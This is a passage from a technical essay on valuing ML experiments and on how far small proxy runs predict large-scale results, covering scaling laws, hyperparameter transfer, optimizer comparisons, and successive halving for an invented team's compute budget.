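The prior mean doesn't appear in this formula. The 20-hour proxy yields half a bit whether the team expects the change to waste 1,000 GPU-hours or 4,000, but the result is worth 200 GPU-hours to the decision in the first case and only one in the second. Information gain also has no upper limit, because once a test is fairly precise, each halving of its error adds about one more bit. But no test of the optimizer change can be worth more than 396 GPU-hours to this production run.

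A team that is tuning a product should normally use the value of information. Information gain is better suited to understanding a mechanism. Suppose training sometimes becomes unstable, and the team has two equally likely explanations that predict opposite results from one run. The run yields one bit of information, even if the team would keep the same recipe for now under either explanation. In that case the run has no value for the immediate decision, but the team may need to know the cause before it can think of a remedy.

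*Optimal experimental design* (Marzouk, 2024) treats information-based criteria as cases of the decision-theoretic approach. If the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that researchers' final beliefs assign to the true value of $\theta$, the value of an experiment is its expected information gain. A team that chooses this measure is in effect making accurate beliefs about $\theta$ its goal.

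The team then has to choose $\theta$. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish information about a model's parameters from information about future observations. A team could learn a lot from a run about why an optimizer works and little about the loss of its next model. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that such measures usually leave out the cost of the experiment and that statisticians don't agree on what counts as a valid measure. The simplest way to account for cost is to compare experiments by bits per GPU-hour.

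Both approaches also require a forecast of how likely each result is under each state of the world. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) states that the method applies whenever researchers can build an appropriate model or simulator of the experiment. Automated laboratories, which recalculate such quantities after every result, depend heavily on having such a model or simulator.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

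#### Overconfident priors

The most obvious danger is an overconfident prior. A team that puts its uncertainty at 1,000 when it is really 2,000 will value the proxy at 2 GPU-hours, skip it and give up an expected net gain of 180. The team may never discover the mistake, because it won't do the runs that would have exposed it.

Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that a responsible manager's probabilities usually rest on a good deal of objective evidence. A machine-learning team's best evidence is its own record of how many past changes helped, and by how much. To build that record, the team should write down before each run the result it expects, the range it would find unsurprising, and the result that would change its decision. People find it easy to believe afterwards that they saw a result coming, and a dated forecast shows whether they did. AI systems can make such forecasts too, and a team can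 score them in the same way.

A team can detect overconfidence from its record fairly quickly. A forecaster who believes the prior standard deviation is 1,000, and knows that the proxy's error is 2,000, expects readings to have a standard deviation of about 2,240. If the prior standard deviation is really 2,000, the readings will have a standard deviation of about 2,830, which is 26 percent larger. After 64 screening runs, the chance error in the measured spread is only about 9 percent, so the team would probably notice the difference. But it has to measure the proxy's error separately, by comparing small runs with large ones, to tell whether the extra spread comes from its prior or from the proxy. It should also run a few tests that the calculation rejects, because otherwise the record will contain only proposals it already thought worth testing.

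#### Values that don't add up

Two proxy runs of the optimizer change with independent errors, each worth 200 GPU-hours alone, are worth 270 together. The second adds only 70 because the first already provides much of the information. That is still more than the 20 hours it takes to run, but listing each run at 200 would make repeated tests of one change look as good as tests of different changes.

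Values do add across separate decisions under certain conditions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers an organization whose total payoff is the sum of one department's payoff and an independent payoff from everything else. If the organization cares only about the average outcome, information that affects only that department is worth the same to the department as to the whole organization. Headquarters can then let each department value its own tests. If the organization is averse to risk, the departments should report the most they would pay for the information, because ranking the same tests by expected gain in utility can give a different order.

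If all 64 proposals had the optimizer change's prior and their savings added up, screening each once would take 1,280 GPU-hours and save about 12,800 on the production run. The team would adopt about 15 changes, of which four or five would be harmful. But savings often don't add up, because two proposals may fix the same weakness, or the recipe may have room for only one of two data mixtures. The team should then value the tests together, by working out which full recipe it would choose after each combination of results. This is impractical for all 64 proposals at once, but manageable for a few small groups of proposals that are likely to interact.

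#### Looking one step ahead

Several runs can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the 20-hour proxy had an error of 6,000 instead of 2,000. One run would be worth about 15 GPU-hours, less than the 20 it uses, so a team that considered only the next run would never start. Four runs with independent errors would be worth about 111 GPU-hours and use 80. A single noisy result is unlikely to overturn a firm belief, but the average of four has a reasonable chance. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that when the prior favors one action, the value of a test usually rises very slowly as the first runs are added, then faster, and then levels off as it approaches the value of perfect information.

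The answer is to value the whole plan rather than only its first run. *Meeting 12*, a set of lecture slides on the value of information, contrasts choosing the whole sample in advance with deciding after each observation whether to take another. If pausing has no downside, deciding after each result is at least as good, because the team can still run all four tests but can also stop after a terrible first result. To value such a plan, the team starts with the last run, works out what it would do after each possible result, and uses that to decide whether the run would be worth doing. It then does the same for each earlier run. The number of possible sequences of results soon becomes unmanageable, so a team will probably look only two or three runs ahead. Repetition reduces only errors that vary from run to run. If tests on small models consistently overestimate the benefit of a change, running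 four of them won't correct the error.

#### Benefits to later projects

If the team counts only the coming production run, it will undervalue results that are useful again later. The main point of *The distinction between inference and decision* (Lindley, 1977) is that every decision that depends on the same unknown needs the same statement of what the evidence shows about it. The team can work that out once and reuse it. If three production runs of the same size will face the same choice about the optimizer change, perfect information is worth about 1,190 GPU-hours instead of 396. An exact full-size test, which was clearly not worth running for one production run, would then be worth more GPU-hours than it uses.

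The estimate should include the experiment's value to later decisions, discounted for the chance that the finding won't carry over to a new architecture or data mixture. This value is easy to overestimate, since almost any experiment might help some future project. Asking the proposer to name the later decision, and say which result would change it, removes most of the vague cases. A record such as "saved 1,500 GPU-hours, give or take 2,000" is also more useful to the next project than "rejected", which shows only that the change didn't suit the current one.

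#### Surprises outside the model

The calculation covers only the results and actions that the team has listed. It leaves out the chance that a run will reveal a bug in the data pipeline or suggest a change that nobody had proposed. The online essay *Value of Information Four Examples* calls the usual assumption a "small world", in which the model is complete and unbiased. In a search problem such as choosing a career, according to the essay, finding out what the options are is probably harder than picking one. The calculation is still useful there, in the essay's view, mainly for deciding when to stop gathering information. Early research has the same difficulty, because nobody can predict the first results very well.

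A team can allow for unexpected findings by reserving part of its compute for runs whose value it can't estimate in advance, and by logging useful findings that it didn't forecast. If one screening run in 50 exposes a problem worth 2,000 GPU-hours to find, surprises add about 40 GPU-hours to the value of an average screening run, which is twice the compute the smallest proxy uses. Without a record of how often surprises occur, the chance of one can't help the team choose between experiments, because any experiment might produce one. If surprises are about as common in small runs as in large ones, that is a reason to prefer many varied small runs to one large one.

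Raiffa and Schlaifer leave the first selection of options to intuition and recommend formal analysis only where the decision-maker thinks it will be worth the effort. A 20-hour proxy costs $30 to $60 at the prices used earlier, which is less than the cost of an hour of a skilled researcher's time. For runs that small, one prior for each broad type of change is probably enough. A full-size run costs 50 times as much, so the team can justify spending time debating its prior.

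## Choosing how small a test can be

The value of the 20-hour proxy run depended on the assumption that its error had a standard deviation of 2,000 GPU-hours. A smaller test uses less compute but is usually less accurate, so the right size depends on how well small results agree with large ones. How well they agree also determines how many useful experiments fit on the machine, which is the factor $x$ in the economic model.

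Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio now called Chinchilla-optimal, makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. At a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. If each processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the invented team's 20-hour run trains a model of about 500 million parameters, its full-size run trains one of about 3.5 billion, and the production run trains one of about 35 billion. The smallest run therefore uses a fiftieth of the full-size run's compute, but its model is only seven times smaller.

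### Ways to make a test cheaper

The team can train a smaller model, or train the same model on fewer tokens. It can also replace the change it wants to test with one that takes less compute, such as fine-tuning a finished model on new data instead of training from scratch with that data included. Or it can use a different metric, such as loss instead of the ability to solve mathematics problems.

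*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from the social sciences to explain the different ways these shortcuts fail. An experiment on a smaller model measures the right effect at the wrong scale, so it may lack external validity, meaning that the effect may not hold in a larger one. An experiment with a substitute treatment or metric may lack construct validity, meaning that it measures a different effect. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same text several times to study how much it memorizes during pretraining. Repetition increases memorization, whereas a model usually forgets text that it saw once early in pretraining, so these experiments overestimate how much private text leaks.

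### How often the small test picks the winner

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of candidates for which the small test and the large one agree on which is better. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs, $\hat{y}$ the small-test score and $y$ the result at the target scale, then

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

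Guessing at random on each pair would give a decision accuracy of 50 percent on average. A rank correlation gives similar information on a scale from −1 (the order is reversed) to 1 (the order is identical). Kendall's version is twice the decision accuracy minus one. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Decision accuracy depends on the error in the value calculation. If the true savings and the errors both follow bell curves, decision accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy's readings and the true savings. The invented team assumed a prior and an error of equal size, which makes $\rho$ about 0.71 and decision accuracy 75 percent. A proxy with 80 percent accuracy would have an error of about 1,450 GPU-hours instead of 2,000, and one screening run of the optimizer change would be worth about 265 GPU-hours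 instead of 200.

Seed noise causes some of the disagreements. Others arise because one method really is better at small scale and worse at large scale. Suppose two invented training methods have losses that fall with compute $C$, in GPU-hours, as

$$L_A=2+1.5\,C^{-0.15}\qquad L_B=2+1.68\,C^{-0.17}$$

| GPU-hours | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.957 | 3.010 | A by 0.053 |
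| 100 | 2.752 | 2.768 | A by 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 2.532 | 2.519 | B by 0.013 |
| 100,000 | 2.267 | 2.237 | B by 0.029 |

The curves cross at about 290 GPU-hours. Given the earlier example's seed noise of 0.0082, A's lead in the smallest test is more than four standard deviations, so the team would reject B with great confidence.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, give the exact condition for a reversal: the trailing method's loss must improve more than the leader's between the two sizes, by a margin larger than the leader's original lead. Here B improves by 0.490 between 20 and 1,000 GPU-hours and A by 0.425. The difference of 0.065 is larger than A's original lead of 0.053, so B overtakes A. A more precise small test would measure the lead better, but it would give no information about how much each method will improve.

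Testing at two sizes gives some warning that the ranking of A and B will reverse. A's lead shrinks from 0.053 at 20 GPU-hours to 0.016 at 100, and a straight line through those two gaps, plotted against the logarithm of compute, predicts that B will lead by 0.036 at 1,000 GPU-hours. B does lead at that size, but the predicted lead is nearly three times the actual one. Extrapolation also magnifies noise. With one run of each method at each size, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.033.

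### How well small runs rank training data

In the most extensive public test, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours. The ranking of collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two would do better at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time. Because the number of tokens grew in proportion to model size, each 150-million-parameter run used around 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

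How small a test can be depends heavily on the benchmark. For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target runs' compute already gave useful rankings. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost no test smaller than the target runs did better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating curves fitted to several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking at a single size. This is surprising, because the curves often crossed, and ranking at one size can't predict a crossing. A likely reason is that extrapolation magnifies noise, as in the example above.

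The 80 percent figure probably makes small runs look more reliable than they are, because Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a formula that depended on model size but not on the data. A company that picks a dataset will then tune its training settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue, in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, that datasets should be compared with each at its own best settings rather than at identical ones. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a popular web collection, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

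They then compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs, using models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tuning the large models separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the datasets was below 0.75. With much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. They recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$.

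To see why this might work, take a single training step with learning rate $\eta$. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the held-out text and $H$ the curvature of the held-out loss, the change in that loss is approximately

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

The first term measures how far the training data moves the model in the direction that improves its predictions on the held-out text. The second depends on how the model responds to large steps, which tuning can change. At a tiny learning rate the second term almost disappears, so the comparison depends mostly on the data. The resulting small models perform poorly, but the team needs them only to rank datasets.

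Wang and colleagues prove the result only for a much simpler kind of model, and their experiments cover only a single pass through the data and target models of at most 1 billion parameters. The first term also favors data that resembles the held-out text, so a team has to choose that text carefully. The remedy is meant for comparing datasets and would make little sense for comparing optimizers, whose purpose is to take better steps.

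Wang and colleagues also measure top-$k$ regret, the gap in loss between the best dataset overall and the best of the $k$ that the small test ranked highest, with both tuned at full size. For small $k$, this regret could exceed 0.25 when the small test used standard learning rates. Top-$k$ regret is often a better guide than decision accuracy, which weights a mix-up between the two worst candidates the same as one between the two best.

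Fine-tuning data shows a similar pattern on a smaller sample. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven data selections from a search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 7-billion-parameter one. The top two swapped places, with only 0.02 points between them, and the third fell to fifth. Testing only the smaller model's top three on the larger model would still have found the best of the seven.

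### Fitting a curve across a ladder of sizes

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size and data. The usual form is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as each grows. To compare two methods, a team:

1. trains each method at several sizes, with a complete learning-rate schedule for every run;
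2. tunes the settings at each size and keeps the best result;
3. fits $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the smaller sizes;
4. checks the prediction on a larger size that it left out of the fit;
5. extrapolates both curves to the target and compares them, allowing for the uncertainty in each.

Step 2 takes far more work than most teams put into it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 to 134 million and tested them at 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. How parameters were counted, which researchers have argued over for years, made little difference.

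Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A team that uses tiny models to save money may therefore lose the benefit if it skips the tuning. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 settings takes at most 256 GPU-hours. The invented team has enough compute to do this for a handful of changes but not for all 64, which could take up to 16,384 GPU-hours.

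Lourie and colleagues used their approach to compare positions for normalization layers, which keep values inside the network in a stable range. Their results favored placing the layers before each block as models grow, a conclusion the field had reached only after years of experience. But the researchers warn that extrapolating losses compounds small errors, and they advise using small models to understand how a method behaves rather than to forecast an exact number. They also expect questions about data to need different techniques.

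Researchers can also use a ladder to draw up a shortlist, which is less ambitious than predicting the winner. Wang and Kanamori studied how many times to repeat a scarce collection of 100 million tokens that made up 80 percent of the training mix. On mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 repetitions than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave a lower loss than 16 in all twelve paired comparisons, by about 0.5, and used half the training tokens.

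Their rule measures each repetition count's distance from the best result at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, fits a line to those distances against the logarithm of model size, and keeps the three counts with the smallest predicted distance at the target size. On medical and legal text, the three always included the best of seven counts, at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Keeping the three counts that did best at 80 million would have missed the best one at 520 million, raising loss by 0.21 on one collection and 0.66 on the other. The whole procedure, including the small runs, would take 65.6 percent less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million. These effects are very large because too much repetition does serious damage, and it is much harder to use a ladder to choose between candidates that differ by 0.01.

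### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Tuning a large model takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and try to reuse its settings. The best learning rate usually changes with width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the settings so that the best values stay roughly the same as width changes. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) traces the transfer method to work by Yang and colleagues in 2021.

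The aim is for every training step to change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Adam, the standard optimizer, changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. A layer with $d$ inputs adds up $d$ weighted values, and since the changes tend to point in the same direction, its output moves by about $\eta d$. If the width doubles, so does the movement. Dividing the learning rate by the width cancels the effect:

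$$\eta\,d\approx\text{constant}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\eta\propto\frac{1}{d}$$

Other optimizers need different rules. For Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, the learning rate should scale with the square root of the matrix's ratio of outputs to inputs, so it is the same for square matrices of any size.

In practice, a team tunes a narrow model thoroughly, applies the rule for each type of layer, and then trains briefly at several widths to check that the layer outputs change by similar amounts. If they do, the team trains the large model without further tuning. The theory assumes very wide networks and a fixed number of training steps, and neither assumption holds exactly. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate still drifted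 for some optimizers, and that weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights, needed its own rule. They advise further checks if the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

### Gains that shrink with scale, and gains that appear late

Comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on tuning. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so some of the claimed gains probably came from a badly tuned baseline.

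Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. They extrapolated the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Rankings also changed with the amount of data. They even changed during training, because loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell, so stopping runs early can give the wrong ranking.

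Qiu and colleagues dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, then used μP and their weight-decay rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW throughout. When the researchers left the learning rate and weight decay unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly vanished.

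The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and report a full check of those predictions only for AdamW, so their Muon runs may have been less well tuned. But their 1.1-times speedup also comes from training on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, whereas Qiu and colleagues used the standard amount and smaller batches. Developers have since trained trillion-parameter models with Muon, which shows that it works at that size but not that AdamW would have been slower. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tuned at 124 and 210 million parameters and extrapolated to 720 million, ranks two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size. A team that reads that an optimizer is "1.4 times faster" should therefore check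 the model size, the amount of data, and how much the baseline was tuned.

A gain that shrinks in larger models may also have a cause that the team can fix, so dropping the idea could mean losing a real improvement. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training from smaller random weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 at 100 million parameters but only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Two parts of the architecture were suppressing the effect in larger models, and the gain returned once the researchers dealt with both.

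The opposite mistake is to reject a change whose benefit appears only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) distinguishes improvements that save the same proportion of compute at every scale from those that save more as compute grows. A small test will undervalue the second kind. *Physics of Language Models* gives a recent example, Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighboring tokens. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, seed noise hid their benefit. With 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them at every size from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion, models with the layers needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score. Cutting training tokens can therefore hide an effect even if the model stays large.

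The idea for the layers had come from models of under 100 million parameters trained on artificial tasks, each designed to exercise one skill. Those runs used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than realistic training. The tasks can show differences that don't appear even in the 8-billion-parameter runs, which took about 40,000 GPU-hours each. For example, none of those large models reliably beat guessing on a simple two-step inference. This is good evidence for small tests of a specific mechanism. But the same research program designed both the tasks and the layers, so it is weaker evidence about how often such tasks would pick the best of many unrelated ideas.

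### Choosing what to measure

A better metric can make a small test more reliable without making it bigger. *Signal and Noise* scores each benchmark by the spread between models relative to the fluctuation within one run:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\frac{(\max_j m_j-\min_j m_j)/\bar{m}}{\text{standard deviation over the last few snapshots}/\text{their mean}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the score of model $j$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average over models. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the signal nor the noise alone predicted it well. Averaging the last few snapshots of each run raised decision accuracy for the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios gave better decisions than using all 57.

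The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong scores with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. A small model may fail every problem in a set and still assign somewhat higher probability to the right answers after training on better data. The table shows decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models are used to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

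| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The mathematics rows look better than they are because decision accuracy here compares the same measure at both sizes. A good result means that small models predict which large model will assign higher probability to the right answers, not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues also tested the more important question of whether the probability of correct answers in small models predicts which large models will solve more problems. It did about 80 percent of the time for programming, but for mathematics it predicted hardly anything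 unless they also scored the large models by probability.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was noisy and even drifted down during training, while much larger models improved steadily on the same data. Their method for addressing this gap, rBridge, has a leading model write out its reasoning for each problem and then measures the probability the small model assigns to that text. It gives more weight to tokens to which the leading model assigned high probability, so that formatting and incidental wording count for less.

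rBridge reached 80.8 percent decision accuracy on the 25 *DataDecide* collections using proxies of under 100 million parameters, and it needed at least 100 times less compute than the best of five other metrics for the same accuracy. That comparison used only two benchmarks, school science and common sense, because the harder ones were too noisy even at the target size of 1.2 billion parameters. For mathematics, Koh and colleagues trained a small model and a large one on the same data and showed that the small model's score closely tracked the large one's accuracy during training. But both models improve as they see more text, so this is much easier than telling which of two datasets is better. They also tested the fitted relationship on one new dataset, and the errors were small. rBridge is a promising metric for reasoning, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify choosing a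 mathematics dataset by this metric alone.

### Why small runs can't establish their own validity

König and colleagues put the general problem in terms of cause and effect. For a training recipe $\psi$, a change $a$ and an outcome $y$, the effect a team wants to know is

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=E[y(a)\mid\psi]-E[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi]$$

where $\varnothing$ means no change. A small experiment estimates the effect for a scaled-down recipe $\psi'$. More seeds and better controls make that estimate more accurate, but they put no limit on the difference between $\tau(a,y;\psi')$ and $\tau(a,y;\psi)$. A ladder of sizes doesn't escape the problem, because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the last rung. Only a larger run can check that. In some cases the small run has nothing to measure at all, as when an ability appears only above a certain size.

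One could reply that this is true of any prediction, and that small runs have a good record. König and colleagues agree that they often work. DeepSeek, for example, accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Such successes are most common for pretraining loss with a fixed mix of data, and the fitted laws often fail when the mix changes. The argument doesn't rule out small tests, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. Theory and a long record of similar cases can justify some trust, though less as new proposals become less like the old ones. The argument also applies to the invented team's full-size runs, which use only a hundredth of the production run's compute.

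### A procedure for the invented team

The team should begin with changes for which it already has full-size results, rerun them at 20 GPU-hours each, and count how many pairs of changes the small test ranks in the same order as the full-size results. Eight changes are too few, because a useless test would score 50 percent on average with a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a score of 75 percent could easily be luck. With 20 changes the standard deviation falls to about 8 points, and the reruns take only 400 GPU-hours. A team without past full-size results can try out metrics on the models that Magnusson and colleagues released. The old changes should resemble the ones the team plans to test, since a small test that ranks datasets well may rank optimizers poorly.

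The team should also measure the proxy's seed noise and convert it from loss to GPU-hours. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute, because loss falls so slowly with compute. At that rate, the error of 2,000 GPU-hours that the team assumed corresponds to only 0.0025 in loss, if the loss is about 2.5. If the seed noise were really 0.0082, the error would be about 6,600 GPU-hours, even against a perfectly measured baseline. Screening the optimizer change would then be worth about 10 GPU-hours, half of what the run uses. Longer runs of larger models may well be less noisy than the one that gave 0.0082, but the team should check, because the noise could determine whether the screening run is worthwhile.

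Tuning each of the 64 proposals over four learning rates would take 5,120 GPU-hours, about half the budget. It takes less compute to screen them all at settings transferred from a well-tuned baseline, then retune those most likely to need it, such as new optimizers and architectures, along with any that narrowly failed. The baseline should get as many tuning attempts as each proposal it is compared with, because the best of four tries will usually beat a single try even when the methods are equally good.

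The remaining proposals need to be tested at a second size. Running 16 of them at 100 GPU-hours each takes 1,600 GPU-hours. The team should look at how each gap changes between the two sizes as well as which candidate is ahead, and keep a candidate that is slightly behind but catching up. Because extrapolation magnifies noise so much, the team should use the trend to decide which candidates stay on the shortlist, not to pick a winner.

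The team should set aside compute for confirmation before screening starts, or the screening runs will use it up. Most single changes are too small for a full-size run to resolve, so the team should confirm the combined recipe against the baseline. If the assumed proxy error was right and the savings add up, the selected changes should save about 12,800 GPU-hours in production, equivalent to about 0.016 in loss. Two full-size runs of each recipe would detect that difference at roughly two standard deviations, even with seed noise of 0.0082. The four runs would take 4,000 GPU-hours, or 40 percent of the budget. If the combined recipe fails, the team should keep the baseline for production and add the failure to its calibration record.

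## Spending the budget in stages and stopping weak candidates early

Screening all 64 proposals once and then retesting the best is a simple case of spending the budget in rounds. After each round, the team drops the weakest candidates and gives the others a longer test. Most of the techniques come from hyperparameter optimization, the automated tuning of settings such as the learning rate, but they suit any list of candidates that a team can test with different amounts of compute.

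### Successive halving

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the simplest technique from research on bandit problems, which are about dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. Given a budget $B$ and $n$ candidates, successive halving works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\log_2 n$ rounds.
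2. Split the round's budget equally among the candidates still in the running.
3. Rank them by their loss on held-out data and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

Each survivor gets twice as much compute as in the round before, because half as many candidates share the same amount.

Jamieson and Talwalkar assume only that each candidate's loss eventually settles at a final value. After $t$ units of training, it may still be up to $\gamma(t)$ away from that value. Two candidates with final losses $\nu_1<\nu_2$ are certain to be in the right order once

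$$\gamma(t)<\frac{\nu_2-\nu_1}{2}$$

Large differences between candidates show up early, so splitting the budget evenly wastes compute on candidates that were clearly bad from the start. In one example with $n$ candidates, the final losses are evenly spaced and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$. An even split can need a budget that grows as $n^2$, while halving needs about $4n\log_2 n$. For 64 candidates, that is 4,096 units against 1,536. In an experiment with 64 settings for a model that predicts film ratings, an even split took two to eight times as long as halving to reach a given error.

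The guarantee is weak, though. Nobody knows how fast $\gamma(t)$ shrinks, so no amount of testing can prove that a dropped candidate wasn't the best. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove only that halving can't do much worse than splitting the budget evenly among all candidates.

Developers still use the method. *Faynt* (2026), a project on models that play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee, started 16 training recipes at 75 million parameters and halved the number still in training four times. This took 31 training segments of equal length, whereas finishing every run would have taken 80. The winning recipe used half the learning rate that the project had carried over from earlier tuning.

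### Three rounds for the invented team

The invented team wants several improvements rather than one, so it stops after three rounds.

| Round | Candidates | GPU-hours each | Total per survivor | Cost of round | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 20 | 20 | 1,280 | 8,720 |
| 2 | 32 | 40 | 60 | 1,280 | 7,440 |
| 3 | 16 | 80 | 140 | 1,280 | 6,160 |

Eight of the 64 candidates survive, and the whole process uses 3,840 GPU-hours. Split evenly, the same compute would give each candidate 60 GPU-hours. Giving every candidate the 140 GPU-hours that each finalist received would take 8,960.

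To compare the two plans, suppose the variance of the test error is inversely proportional to the compute used, the tests have no lasting bias, and the team combines each candidate's results from all rounds. The error then falls from 2,000 GPU-hours in the smallest test to about 1,150 after 60 GPU-hours of testing and 760 after 140. With the earlier prior, the best of the 64 changes would save about 3,700 GPU-hours in production. The change that looks best under even spending would save about 3,050 on average, and the one that looks best after halving would save about 3,400. The first cut is fairly safe on these assumptions, because a change that saves 3,700 has only a 1 percent chance of landing in the bottom half.

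Halving helps less when a team can adopt many changes at once. It gives the longest tests to the leading candidates, which the team would probably adopt anyway, and stops testing many whose value is still uncertain. If savings are additive and the team adopts every change with a positive revised estimate, both plans save about 19,500 GPU-hours. Adopting only the eight survivors would save about 16,500, because most of the eight candidates cut in the last round would also have helped. The team should therefore keep the estimate for each candidate it stops testing, and still adopt the change if that estimate is positive.

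### Hyperband and the choice of how harshly to cut

A team using successive halving has to choose between testing many candidates briefly at first and testing fewer for longer. The right choice depends on how quickly good candidates separate from bad ones, which the team usually doesn't know. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) therefore runs several versions of successive halving, ranging from very aggressive early stopping to very little. In the paper's main example, each cut keeps a third of the candidates, and no candidate trains for more than 81 units.

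| Version | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harshest | 81 candidates, 1 unit each | 27 at 3, 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| Harsh | 27 candidates, 3 units each | 9 at 9, 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| Middle | 9 candidates, 9 units each | 3 at 27, 1 at 81 |
| Gentle | 6 candidates, 27 units each | 2 at 81 |
| No early cuts | 5 candidates, 81 units each | none |

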